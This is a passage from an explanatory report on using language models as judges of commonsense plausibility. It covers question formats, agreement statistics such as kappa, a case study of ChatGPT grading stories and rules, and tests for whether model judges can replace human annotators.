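# Using a language model to judge commonsense plausibility

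## What commonsense plausibility is and how it is labelled

Commonsense plausibility is the degree to which a statement about everyday life seems reasonable to a person with ordinary knowledge of the world. It matters to people who build and study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models can write fluent text that contradicts what every adult knows. Researchers used to pay people to mark which text made sense. Many now use a language model as the judge instead. They ask it whether each statement agrees with common sense and report the share of "yes" answers, called the acceptance rate, as a measure of quality.

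Researchers disagree about how far to trust the acceptance rate from a language model judge. Some let the judge replace human labellers, others trust it only to compare texts it has graded under the same conditions, and others use it only to help human labellers.

### Commonsense statements

*VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that scores statements for plausibility. The paper defines a commonsense statement as a declarative statement in natural language that makes sense without further context, is objectively correct or incorrect, and can be judged using widely held knowledge about the world. This definition excludes database rows, which are not natural language, and questions such as "Do cats climb trees?" It also excludes "He left it there afterwards", which needs context, and "Mondays are worse than Tuesdays", which has no objective answer. The paper's own example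 of an out-of-scope statement is "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia", which meets every condition except the last because it is encyclopedic knowledge that a sensible adult may not have.

The last condition also separates the task from fact-checking, where a checker looks for a text that supports or contradicts a claim. For common sense there is often no such text, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (Eichel and Schulte im Walde, 2024) gives the example of breathing, which everyone does all the time, though texts are much more likely to mention people dying.

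Liu and colleagues treat correctness as a matter of yes or no. Their model gives a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that a statement is correct, with 0.5 as the threshold for accepting it. Eichel and Schulte im Walde treat plausibility itself as a matter of degree. Eating a strawberry is highly plausible, eating a pebble is less so but still plausible, and eating a skyscraper is implausible. Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) use finer grades in *STRIVE*. In one example, somebody catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field, and only the person changes. A goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. Converting these grades to yes-or-no labels requires a threshold, and the cases near it are hard to label.

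### True, probable, typical, possible

Plausibility is easy to confuse with truth and probability. "The woman next door owns a bicycle" is plausible whether or not she owns one. "Anna threw a six on her first try" is plausible even though a die lands on six only one time in six.

Plausibility is broader than typicality but narrower than possibility. *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* (2018) opens with the example of a man swallowing a candy, a paintball or a desk. Swallowing the candy is typical, swallowing the paintball is plausible but not typical, and swallowing the desk is implausible. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) points out that a falling wine glass may bounce, since it could land on a trampoline. The bounce is technically possible, but far from what one would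 expect of a wine glass.

Researchers define "plausible" differently. Palta and colleagues use a scale on which "likely" ranks above "plausible". Some of the human ratings in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) came from people who were told that "plausible" meant likely to occur in the real world. Anna's six could count as plausible under one set of instructions but not the other, so a plausibility score means little unless readers know what instructions the raters were given.

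### Forms of the question

In the simplest format, the judge reads one statement and answers yes or no. For example, one prompt that Kauf and colleagues tried gives the sentence "The nanny tutored the boy" and asks whether it is plausible. *COM2SENSE* (2021) uses a true-or-false version, with about 4,000 pairs of similar sentences in which a small change of wording flips the answer. The best models of the time judged about 71% of single sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only about 51% of pairs. That is close to 0.71 × 0.71, the result expected if getting one sentence right were independent of getting the other right. Scoring by pairs also detects a model that answers "true" to everything, since it would get half the sentences right but no pairs.

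In a second form, the task is to pick the better or the worse of two statements. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition in which systems had to find the sentence that does not make sense in pairs such as "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge". People chose correctly 99.1% of the time and the best system 97.0%. However, the pairs were unusually clear. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote them, and the organisers accepted only around 30% of their submissions.

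Rating scales record degrees of plausibility. Palta and colleagues use five steps: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. Eichel and Schulte im Walde gave their raters a slider from 1 (implausible) to 5 (plausible) and required them to move it off the middle. Researchers often reduce such ratings to yes or no, and the names of the steps then affect which label an event gets. Eichel and Schulte im Walde treat eating a pebble as plausible, but many people would probably rate it "farfetched" on a scale that had that step.

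The last form is a probability taken from the model's output. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), a study of models that simulate customers, gives a standard recipe. The experimenter instructs the model to answer exactly YES or NO, then divides the probability of YES at the first token by the combined probability of YES and NO. If YES has 0.60 and NO has 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Some commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so experimenters have to ask the model to write a number from 0 to 100 instead.

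One can also score a sentence by the probability the model assigns to it, without asking the model a question. Kauf and colleagues add up the logarithms of the token probabilities in "The nanny tutored the boy" and compare the total with that for "The boy tutored the nanny". Common words raise the total and length lowers it, so it doesn't measure plausibility alone. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), models were worse at ranking a possible event above an impossible one when the impossible version contained the more frequent word or the word more closely related to its context.

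The form can change the result a great deal. Kauf and colleagues tested a small chat model, Mistral with 7 billion parameters, on pairs like the nanny and the boy:

| Form of the question | Pairs correct | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more plausible sentence | 84% | 50% |
| Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | 73% | 50% |
| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 61% | 50% |
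| Answer yes or no on each sentence, both right | 46% | 25% |

Blind guessing is right less often in the yes-or-no form, so 84% and 46% are not directly comparable. If the model had the answer to some share of the pairs and guessed blindly on the rest, that share would be 68% when it chooses and 28% when it answers yes or no. Larger models do better on direct questions, so the size of this gap is specific to a small model from 2023, but there is a more general explanation for why the model does better when it chooses.

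### Why choosing is easier than accepting or rejecting

Judging a single statement requires both an estimate of its plausibility and a threshold for accepting it, while picking the less plausible of two statements requires only ranking them. A judge whose threshold is far too low will accept a statement about putting an elephant in the fridge, but it can still rank that statement below one about putting a turkey there.

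Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise, can quantify this. Suppose each statement produces a noisy impression of plausibility. The impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for acceptable statements is one unit higher than the average for unacceptable ones. With equal numbers of both, a judge whose line lies halfway between the two averages labels 69% of single statements correctly. Given one statement of each kind to compare, the same judge picks the right one 76% of the time, because it has two impressions to go on. If the line is lowered by 1.5 units, the judge accepts 98% of the acceptable statements and 84% of the unacceptable ones. Its accuracy on single statements drops to 57%, while its accuracy on pairs stays at 76%. A tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the statement is called answer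 bias, and asking for a choice between two statements removes it. A habit of picking whichever statement comes first is a separate problem, which experimenters handle by showing each pair in both orders.

Bias does not account for the whole difference. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested seventeen models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word carries the stress. The models, especially the larger ones, generally did better when choosing between the two sentences than when answering yes-or-no questions. Pasternak scored the yes-or-no answers by whether the model leaned further towards "yes" for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a constant lean towards "yes" could not have lowered the result. Pasternak's explanation is that seeing two sentences side by side makes the criterion clear. In the same way,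 mentioning the turkey and the elephant together makes it clear that the question is about size. The experiment tested linguistic acceptability rather than common sense, and Pasternak allows that better wording might improve the yes-or-no results.

People, too, seem to find it easier to choose the best answer than to rate answers one at a time. When Palta and colleagues had people rate answers to commonsense questions individually, agreement between raters was 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.64 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When people saw all the answers and picked the best, agreement was 0.66 and 0.71. The comparison is rough because ratings and choices are different kinds of answer.

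Asking which of two statements is more plausible is easier than asking whether one statement is plausible, but it gives less information, because both statements may be absurd or both may be fine. To report what share of a model's output makes sense, a researcher has to ask about each statement separately.

### From paid annotators to chat models

People labelled commonsense plausibility before language models did. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to generate millions of everyday inferences, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape", and hired crowd workers to grade a sample. Three workers graded each item as "always/often", "sometimes/likely", "farfetched/never", "invalid" or "too unfamiliar to judge". The first two answers counted as accepting the item and the next two as rejecting it. West and colleagues paid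 $0.17 for a task of several items, which they expected to take at most 30 seconds.

Grading millions of items this way was impractical, so West and colleagues collected human labels for 10,000 items and trained a small model, a "critic", to predict them. They then used the critic to filter the rest. Human graders accepted 78.5% of the unfiltered collection and 96.4% of the items that passed the strictest filter, which kept 38% of the collection. Such critics worked best on text similar to their training data. To build a more general model, Liu and colleagues trained Vera on about 7 million statements from 21 sources. It outscored the chat models of early 2023 on their benchmarks.

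Chat models made the training step unnecessary. Bian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression*, gave ChatGPT a passage, asked whether it aligned with common sense, and told it to answer only "yes" or "no". The prompt didn't define common sense or give examples. Researchers now use stronger models and often longer instructions. Baghel and colleagues had six models grade scenes like the one with the soccer ball, and compared the results with 960 ratings from eight undergraduate researchers. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, agreed with people closely enough to pass the study's main test. Even the best model was right on only 57% of the slightly implausible scenes, like the one with the hockey player.

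Cost was a major reason for the change. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar features. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label. Speed was another reason, since a program can send thousands of prompts while a researcher is still recruiting annotators.

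The third attraction was repeatability. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's labels agreed with one another more often than those of crowd workers or trained annotators did. Crowd workers were a weak standard of comparison, though. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that they agreed with the study's other human coders less than language models did. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) also relays a warning from an earlier researcher, Reiss, that ChatGPT-3.5 can give different answers to identical prompts. A model can also give the same wrong label every time, so researchers have people label a sample of the same items and compare the two sets of labels.

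### Measuring a judge against people

The following table is invented. A judge and a person each labelled the same 100 statements. The person's answers serve as the standard, although people disagree with one another about some statements.

| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: yes** | 89 | 8 | 97 |
| **Judge: no** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge accepts 97% of the statements (its acceptance rate, q), and the person accepts 90% (the true rate, p). The judge overstates quality by 7 points because it wrongly accepts eight statements and wrongly rejects one.

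The two agree on 89 + 2 statements, so agreement is 91%. That is only one percentage point better than a judge that answers "yes" to everything without reading, which would agree with the person on all 90 acceptable statements and score 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each says yes. Here both would say yes by chance in 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873 of cases, and both would say no in 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, which makes 0.876 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was available:

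κ = (0.91 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) ≈ 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that always says yes gets 0. West and colleagues' crowd workers agreed with one another 90.5% of the time, but their kappa (in a version for more than two labellers) was only about 0.41.

Two rates show which kind of mistake a judge makes, which kappa does not. The correct acceptance rate, s, is the share of acceptable statements that the judge accepts. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of unacceptable statements that it accepts. The judge's discrimination is s − f.

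| | Judge in the table | Judge that always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 91% | 90% |
| Kappa | about 0.27 | 0 |
| s | 89/90, about 0.99 | 1 |
| f | 8/10, or 0.80 | 1 |
| Discrimination, s − f | about 0.19 | 0 |

The judge accepts almost every acceptable statement, but it also accepts eight of the ten unacceptable ones. Its agreement with the person is 91% mainly because the set contains so few unacceptable statements. If half the statements were unacceptable and s and f stayed the same, agreement would fall to about 59%.

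The 90 acceptable statements give a fairly precise estimate of s, but the estimate of f is based on only ten bad statements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so this human check is too small to show whether the judge misses half of the bad statements or nearly all of them.

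## An example: ChatGPT grading stories and rules

The prompt that told ChatGPT to answer only "yes" or "no" comes from a 2024 study in which Bian and colleagues compared two ways of getting commonsense knowledge out of a language model. They asked for explicit rules, such as "people keep milk in the fridge so that it doesn't spoil", and for short stories, such as one in which somebody puts the milk away. To find out which agreed better with common sense, they used ChatGPT to grade thousands of texts and labelled a small sample themselves.

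There was reason to expect stories to do better than rules. Language models learn from text, and people seldom write down everyday rules, but their stories about daily life follow them.

### Writing the stories and rules

ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca wrote the texts. Other research groups had built Vicuna and Alpaca on Meta's Llama. The questions came from 28 existing datasets of commonsense questions, with 100 taken from each. For every question, each model wrote a story and a paragraph of rules, which made 2,800 of each per model and 16,800 texts in all. The study calls each paragraph of rules a "rule", although it can contain several.

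The prompts described a fictional person called Jane who is thinking about the question. The story prompt requested an experience that Jane might recall, and the rule prompt requested commonsense rules she might recall. The prompts used Jane because a model asked about its own past may reply that an AI has no experiences. Both prompts told the model not to guess the answer.

In one flawed story Vicuna wrote for a question about where adults use glue sticks, Jane watches a friend in a kitchen glue a decoration onto a cake and is impressed by how well it sticks. Vera, the plausibility model described earlier, scored it 0.657, high enough to accept it. A rule for the same question might be that office workers use glue sticks to attach paper to boards.

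A story is also easier to get right than a rule in one respect, because it only has to describe something that could happen once. A lenient reader could accept a story in which a friend glues something to a cake, perhaps for a display, but "People use glue sticks to decorate cakes" is a general claim, and it is false. The stories were longer, though, which left more room for mistakes.

Some of the source questions are not about common sense as this report uses the term. Seven of the 28 datasets consist of science questions, including one about which parts of the body have the most thermoreceptors (nerve endings that sense temperature). Few adults could answer that without looking it up. Bian and colleagues acknowledge the problem but kept the datasets because other commonsense studies use them.

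### The judge and its prompt

The judge was gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to programmers. For each text, the prompt included an instruction to evaluate the sentences using the model's commonsense knowledge, followed by the question "Does the sentences align with your common sense?"

The prompt doesn't define common sense or give a rule for labeling a paragraph with five sensible sentences and one absurd one. "Unsure" was not an available label. The labels also came without reasons, so a reader cannot tell which sentence led to a rejection.

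The study's 28 datasets include true-or-false questions with known answers, which give some evidence of how well ChatGPT could do this kind of task. Without a story or rule, ChatGPT was right on 70% of the statements in COM2SENSE, the paired sentences described earlier. It was right on 65% of CommonsenseQA 2.0, whose yes-or-no questions came from a game in which players tried to fool an AI system. Guessing would give 50% on both. ChatGPT scored 92% on the pairs from the SemEval competition, where the task was to pick which of two statements goes against common sense.

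The COM2SENSE result gives a rough value for the judge's discrimination, s − f. Half of the statements are false, so accuracy is the average of s and 1 − f. An accuracy of 0.70 therefore means that s − f is about 0.41, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. The COM2SENSE statements are meant to be difficult, and ordinary stories may be easier to judge.

### What the judge and the authors found

The authors labelled 50 stories and 50 rules from each model by hand. The table compares the share they accepted with the judge's acceptance rate for the full 2,800.

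| Written by | Stories, judge | Stories, authors | Rules, judge | Rules, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.42% | 96% | 98.56% | 90% |
| Vicuna | 98.82% | 94% | 96.21% | 92% |
| Alpaca | 95.39% | 88% | 93.25% | 78% |
| Average | 97.9% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 86.7% |

Stories did better than rules for all three models, whether the judge or the authors did the labelling, so the human check agrees with the judge on the study's question. Alpaca also came last on both stories and rules with either set of labels.

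The judge accepted more of the texts than the authors did. Averaged over all six groups, it accepted about 97% and the authors about 90%. Its rate was higher in every group, by 3 points for ChatGPT's stories at the low end and 15 points for Alpaca's rules at the high end.

They also differ on how far stories were ahead. The judge put the average lead at 1.9 points, and the authors put it at 6. For the individual models the two sets of labels do not even agree on where the lead was large:

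| Written by | Lead of stories, judge | Lead of stories, authors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.9 points | 6 points |
| Vicuna | 2.6 points | 2 points |
| Alpaca | 2.1 points | 10 points |

The gap was widest for Vicuna in the judge's labels but narrowest for Vicuna in the authors' labels. The two sets of labels also differ on whether ChatGPT or Vicuna wrote better rules, though the authors labeled 46 of Vicuna's rules acceptable and 45 of ChatGPT's. With 50 texts in a group, a single label changes the result by 2 percentage points, so the human figures for any one model are very rough.

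### The authors' caveat

In their limitations section, Bian and colleagues write that the judge's figures serve only to compare stories with rules and "should not be regarded as absolute accuracy", so the figures don't measure how often the models get common sense right. They explain that labelling every text by hand was impractical for them, and that future studies need to include more human evaluation.

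The claim in the paper's abstract stays within this limit because it is only a comparison: stories show higher commonsense accuracy than rules. The same judge graded both formats with the same prompt, and if it made the same kinds of mistake with each, it could score both far too high and still rank them correctly. Quoting the 99.42% as the share of ChatGPT's stories that make sense would be a use the paper warns against.

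In a second check, the researchers read the texts that the judge had rejected and confirmed that these did conflict with common sense. The acceptance rates imply about 500 rejections among the 16,800 texts, so this check covered more texts than the 300 in the human sample. It shows that the judge seldom or never rejected an acceptable text, so s, the correct acceptance rate, is very close to 1.

However, reading the rejected texts cannot reveal bad texts that the judge accepted. The human sample allows a rough estimate of their number. If the sample was typical of the whole collection, about 10.3% of all texts were unacceptable. The judge rejected about 3.1% of all texts, all of them correctly, so it would have caught only three in ten of the unacceptable ones. That puts f, the false acceptance rate, at about 0.7 and discrimination at about 0.3. This is fairly close to the 0.41 from COM2SENSE,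 although both are rough estimates and the texts are very different.

Part of the paper's case for stories comes from a test that doesn't use the judge. The models read the stories or rules as background before answering the dataset questions, and their answers were scored against the datasets' own. Stories helped more than rules on questions about daily events, and rules helped more on scientific ones. Rules also did better on the three datasets that involve spotting false statements. On COM2SENSE, for instance, ChatGPT scored 75% after reading rules, 70% with no background reading, and 66% after reading stories. The test measures whether a text helps a model answer a question, and a sensible story may not help if it drifts off the subject.

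To examine such failures, the authors collected questions that Vicuna had answered correctly on its own but got wrong after reading its stories, and sorted the 1,390 stories involved by hand. In 26.6% of cases, the problem was an uncommon or incorrect scenario. The judge had rejected only 1.2% of Vicuna's stories. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the hand-sorted stories were chosen because they had led to wrong answers, and an uncommon scenario may still be acceptable. Still, they show that Vicuna could produce a good number of questionable stories.

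### Limits of the human sample

The hand-labelled texts all came from one of the 28 datasets, so the judge's 97% and the authors' 90% differ both in who did the labelling and in which questions the texts were about. The judge may have been less generous than the table suggests if that dataset was harder than most, and was more generous if it was easier.

Accuracy can differ greatly between datasets, so a check on one may not reveal problems with another. In an earlier study, *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for the background knowledge behind questions from 11 datasets and labelled all 775 of its descriptions by hand. On average, 82.66% were correct. The figure was 91.92% for CommonsenseQA, a general collection, but 54.92% for Social IQA, which is about how people behave towards one another. Both datasets are among the 28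 in the later study.

The 2023 labels also followed a demanding standard. For a question about how to make an outdoor pillow, the dataset's answer was to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band. ChatGPT wrote that such a pillow was unlikely to be durable or comfortable. The authors marked this as incorrect because it contradicted the dataset's answer, though many people would agree with ChatGPT. The 82.66% therefore can't safely be compared directly with the 90% that the authors gave ChatGPT's rules a year later.

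Bian and colleagues labelled the 2024 sample themselves. They knew the subject well, but they also knew what the study was testing and had reason to expect stories to do better. Researchers usually guard against such bias with blinding, which means hiding information that might sway the labellers, but the paper doesn't report any. Labellers can always see whether a text is a story, but the researchers could have hidden which model wrote it and how the judge had graded it, or recruited labellers who did not know the hypothesis.

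Two features of the main comparison could also have affected the judge's labels. The stories are longer, so the judge has more text to process before it answers, and a model might rate a long, fluent narrative higher than a list of bare claims. ChatGPT also graded its own texts in a third of the cases. It accepted them at the highest rates in both formats, but the authors also rated its stories highest, so this alone is not evidence of self-preference. Comparing a model's stories with the same model's rules removes any general bias the judge has toward the model that wrote the texts. It would not remove a specific bias toward stories, and the published rates cannot show whether the judge had one.

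### Why the authors used a judge, and why nobody can easily rerun it

Much of the appeal of automatic labels is the time they save, as the 2023 study shows. Bian and colleagues estimated that their manual analysis of the 775 descriptions and 855 shorter pieces of knowledge took 80 to 100 hours, and they called for automated ways to evaluate what models know. At the same pace, labelling the 16,800 stories and rules would have taken roughly 800 to 1,000 hours. A sample would have been enough to estimate an average, but only 300 texts, less than 2% of the total, were labelled by hand.

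Repeating the automatic part has since become harder. In April 2026, OpenAI's list of models due for retirement, *Deprecations*, gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo. By November, the model was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead. Researchers could label the same stories and rules with gpt-5.6-terra, the newer model OpenAI recommended as a replacement, but it may make different mistakes, and its labels would not show which bad texts the original model had accepted.

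## The view that a model can replace human annotators

The judge in the story study was an early chat model, and a more capable one might label statements well enough to replace people. On this view, a language model is another annotator and should meet the same standard as human annotators, who are also imperfect. The crowd workers who graded GPT-3's everyday inferences often disagreed with one another, but their labels were good enough to train a useful filter.

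Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) give the main argument for this standard in *AltRA-Test*. When there is no outside answer to check against, human judgment defines the correct label. Individual people sometimes disagree with the majority, so even a person would not score 100% against it. A judge's score therefore means little until somebody has measured how well people do. For example, a judge that matches the majority on 85% of statements is as good as a person if people average 85%, but clearly worse if they average 97%.

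The other arguments for replacing annotators are practical. Models are fast and cheap, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) add in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that models don't get tired or misread the guidelines as people do. Because human labels cost much more, Calderon and colleagues would accept a model that is slightly worse than a person.

### Near-human scores on pairs of sentences

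On one commonsense task, models come very close to human accuracy. *Zero-Shot Commonsense Validation and Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Alfugaha and AL-Smadi, 2025) tested several models on the 1,000 test pairs from the SemEval-2020 competition, asking which statement in each pair was against common sense. The models had no special training for the task. Meta's LLaMA3-70B was correct on 98.4% of pairs, compared with 99.1% for people and 97.0% for the best system of 2020. Google's much smaller Gemma2-9B scored 97.9%.

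Some of the remaining errors may come from the dataset. LLaMA3-70B was marked wrong for picking "The dog pounced on the rabbit" as the nonsensical sentence, but the official answer, "The cat pounced on the rabbit", is no more absurd. Other errors are harder to blame on the dataset. For example, all four models rejected "She purchased four theater tickets" and accepted "She purchased four supermarket tickets". A fourth model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored only 66%, which Alfugaha and AL-Smadi attribute to it often adding explanations where the scoring procedure expected a bare answer.

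LLaMA3-70B's score of 98.4% means that it can nearly always rank a sensible sentence above a nonsensical one when the difference is clear. The score doesn't measure how well the model judges statements on their own, because the task guarantees that exactly one sentence in each pair is wrong. In the bell-curve model from the first section, a judge that gets 98.4% of pairs right has average impressions of sensible and nonsensical statements about 3 units apart. With its threshold halfway between those averages, it would label about 94% of single statements correctly. If the threshold were 1.5 units lower, it would still get 98.4% of pairs right, but it would accept about half of the nonsensical statements.

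ChatGPT did much better on the SemEval pairs than on the single statements in COM2SENSE, although the COM2SENSE statements are also harder. The SemEval answers have been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

### How closely judges match people in recent studies

Several recent studies of related tasks measured both how well a judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another:

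- Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, had GPT-4.1 grade how strongly a text supported a government restriction, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, studied how models misunderstand implied meanings. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into five overlapping types, such as taking a remark too literally.
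- Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Organized Group Behavior*, used GPT-4.1 to compare predictions about what an organisation would do with what it did. The labels were "entail", "neutral" and "contradict".
- Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three models decide whether a video supported a claim that cited it.

| Study | Items people labelled | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people |
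|---|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | 100 | 56% (kappa 0.43) | 80% with one person, 62% with the other |
| Park and colleagues | 40 | 83.8% (kappa 0.63) | 82.6% (kappa 0.61) |
| Zou and colleagues | 100 | 78% (kappa 0.67) | 73% (kappa 0.60) |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | 49 for people, about 100 per person for judges | 87.8% | 80% to 95% |

The model judges agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another, as the replacement view predicts. But the samples are small, and with 100 items the margin of error on a figure like 73% is about 9 percentage points either way.

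The human standard is also easy to meet when people disagree a lot. The two graduate students who graded texts for Samway and colleagues gave the same grade only 56% of the time, so the judge could disagree with one student on 38% of texts and still match that student's grades more often than the other student did. When the students disagreed, their grades were nearly always one step apart, which suggests that they understood the scale in roughly the same way but set the boundaries between grades in different places. If the researchers had reduced the grades to yes or no, the result could have depended heavily on which student's boundary they used.

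The 73% and 78% reported by Zou and colleagues measure different things. The 78% is how often two people agreed with each other. The 73% is how often the judge agreed with a final label, for which a third person settled any disagreement between those two. Out of every 100 items, the two people agreed on 78, and at most one of them could match the final label on each of the other 22, so on average they matched it up to 89% of the time. This makes the judge look considerably worse than a person, but the comparison favours people because their own labels helped decide the final one. A fair test would compare the judge and a person with the same group of other people.

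A newer model does not always agree with people more often. Park and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 on their error types, and it agreed with people 77.2% of the time, less often than GPT-4.1-mini. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1-mini had drawn up the error types. With only 40 errors, chance could also explain much of the difference.

Judges that usually agree with people can also differ greatly in strictness. The three judges that Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used all agreed with people on at least 80% of claims. Over the full set of nearly 12,000 claims, the share they marked as unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, so a researcher's estimate of that share could vary fivefold depending on which acceptable judge they used. GPT-5.2 was the strictest and often rejected claims for overstating the video's content.

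### Agreement varies by task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the earlier comparisons, found no general answer to whether models can replace people. It introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels, and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o, one of the best models, had a kappa of 0.84 with people on one test of whether an answer followed instructions. On one set of conversations that people had labelled for safety, its kappa was −0.24, worse than chance.

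How hard the tasks are for people explains only part of this variation. On a dataset about whether summaries are factually consistent, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72, and a typical person's kappa with the group was 0.74. On a dataset about the quality of replies in conversation, the figures were 0.05 and 0.58. One task, rating from 1 to 5 how plausible it was that a reply belonged to a telephone conversation, was close to judging commonsense plausibility. On that task, the rank correlation (1 when two sets of ratings put the items in the same order) was 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for a typical person.

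All the models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on model-written text, which is what researchers mostly use judges to grade. The models tested in JUDGE-BENCH are now old, and newer ones may do better, but Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for each new task.

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), another study from that year, deals more directly with common sense. It collected 3,500 short explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five people rated each one on eight criteria, including whether its facts were generally true and whether it contained unnecessary information. The researchers then replaced one randomly chosen person's ratings with a model's and again measured agreement among the five sets of ratings. Agreement stayed the same or rose on most criteria with GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Mixtral, but fell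 on most with the smaller Gemma-2.

The larger models did well when judged by human agreement. But Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing people completely, because the models did not always match the majority. The best model's correlation with the majority was 0.93 on whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers, but only 0.54 on whether it included unnecessary information.

Another experiment tested whether a model could replace a missing annotator. The majority label of three people correlated at 0.89 with the majority label of all five, but that of two people and a model correlated at only 0.83. This comparison somewhat favors the third person, whose vote also counted toward the five-person label. Adding a model to three or four people made almost no difference.

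### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the replacement view into a statistical procedure, the alternative annotator test. It compares the model and each person with the same group of other people, which avoids the problem in the group-behaviour study. For yes-or-no labels it works as follows:

1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items.
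2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside. The higher share wins the item, and equal shares are a tie.
3. The researcher calculates how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
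4. The researcher subtracts a penalty, written ε, from the person's figure to reflect the higher cost of human labels. A significance test then checks whether the model's figure is higher than what is left.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, suppose two people and the model accept a statement, and a third person rejects it. The model wins when the third person is set aside, because it agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither. It ties when either of the first two is set aside, because the model and that person each agree with one of the remaining two.

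Without the penalty, a model exactly as good as a person would nearly always fail, because the test would require evidence that the model is better. With a penalty of 0.1, the model can be a few points worse than a person and still pass.

This leniency is risky when nearly all the statements are acceptable. Suppose three people label 100 statements. All three accept 88 and all three reject 6. On the other 6, one person rejects and two accept, with each person dissenting twice. A judge that always answers "yes" is then compared with each person. It loses on the 6 statements that everybody rejected, wins on the 2 that only this person rejected, and ties on the other 92. The judge therefore wins or ties on 94% of the statements, and the person on 98%. With a penalty of 0.1, the judge has to beat only 88%. It does so by a statistically significant margin against all three people, so it passes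 the test. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which anyone testing a commonsense judge on mostly sensible text would need.

The newer test from Omar and colleagues replaces one human label per item with the model's and compares agreement before and after, using a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the model passes only if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. In the invented example, the judge that always says "yes" would more than double the disagreement, so it would fail. The test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, which makes it practical for crowd work.

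The two studies give different impressions of how often models pass. Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four styles of prompt, and on nine of ten datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Omar and colleagues instead counted every pairing of a judge with a dataset. The judge passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task.

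### What the view must assume

A researcher who runs one of these tests on a sample of their own statements has to assume only that the rest are like the sample. Many researchers instead rely on somebody else's study in which a model agreed with people. They have to assume that agreement on one task carries over to another, and the results from JUDGE-BENCH and Omar and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't.

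Even two commonsense tasks can differ too much for a judge's accuracy on one to carry over to the other. A judge that can tell which of two short sentences is absurd may not notice one absurd sentence in a long, fluent story. It is safest to test the judge on the same kind of text, and with the same prompt, that the study will use. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. With three people labelling each item, that comes to 300 labels, the same number it would have taken to label each of the 300 texts sampled in the story study once.

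## The view that only comparisons can be trusted

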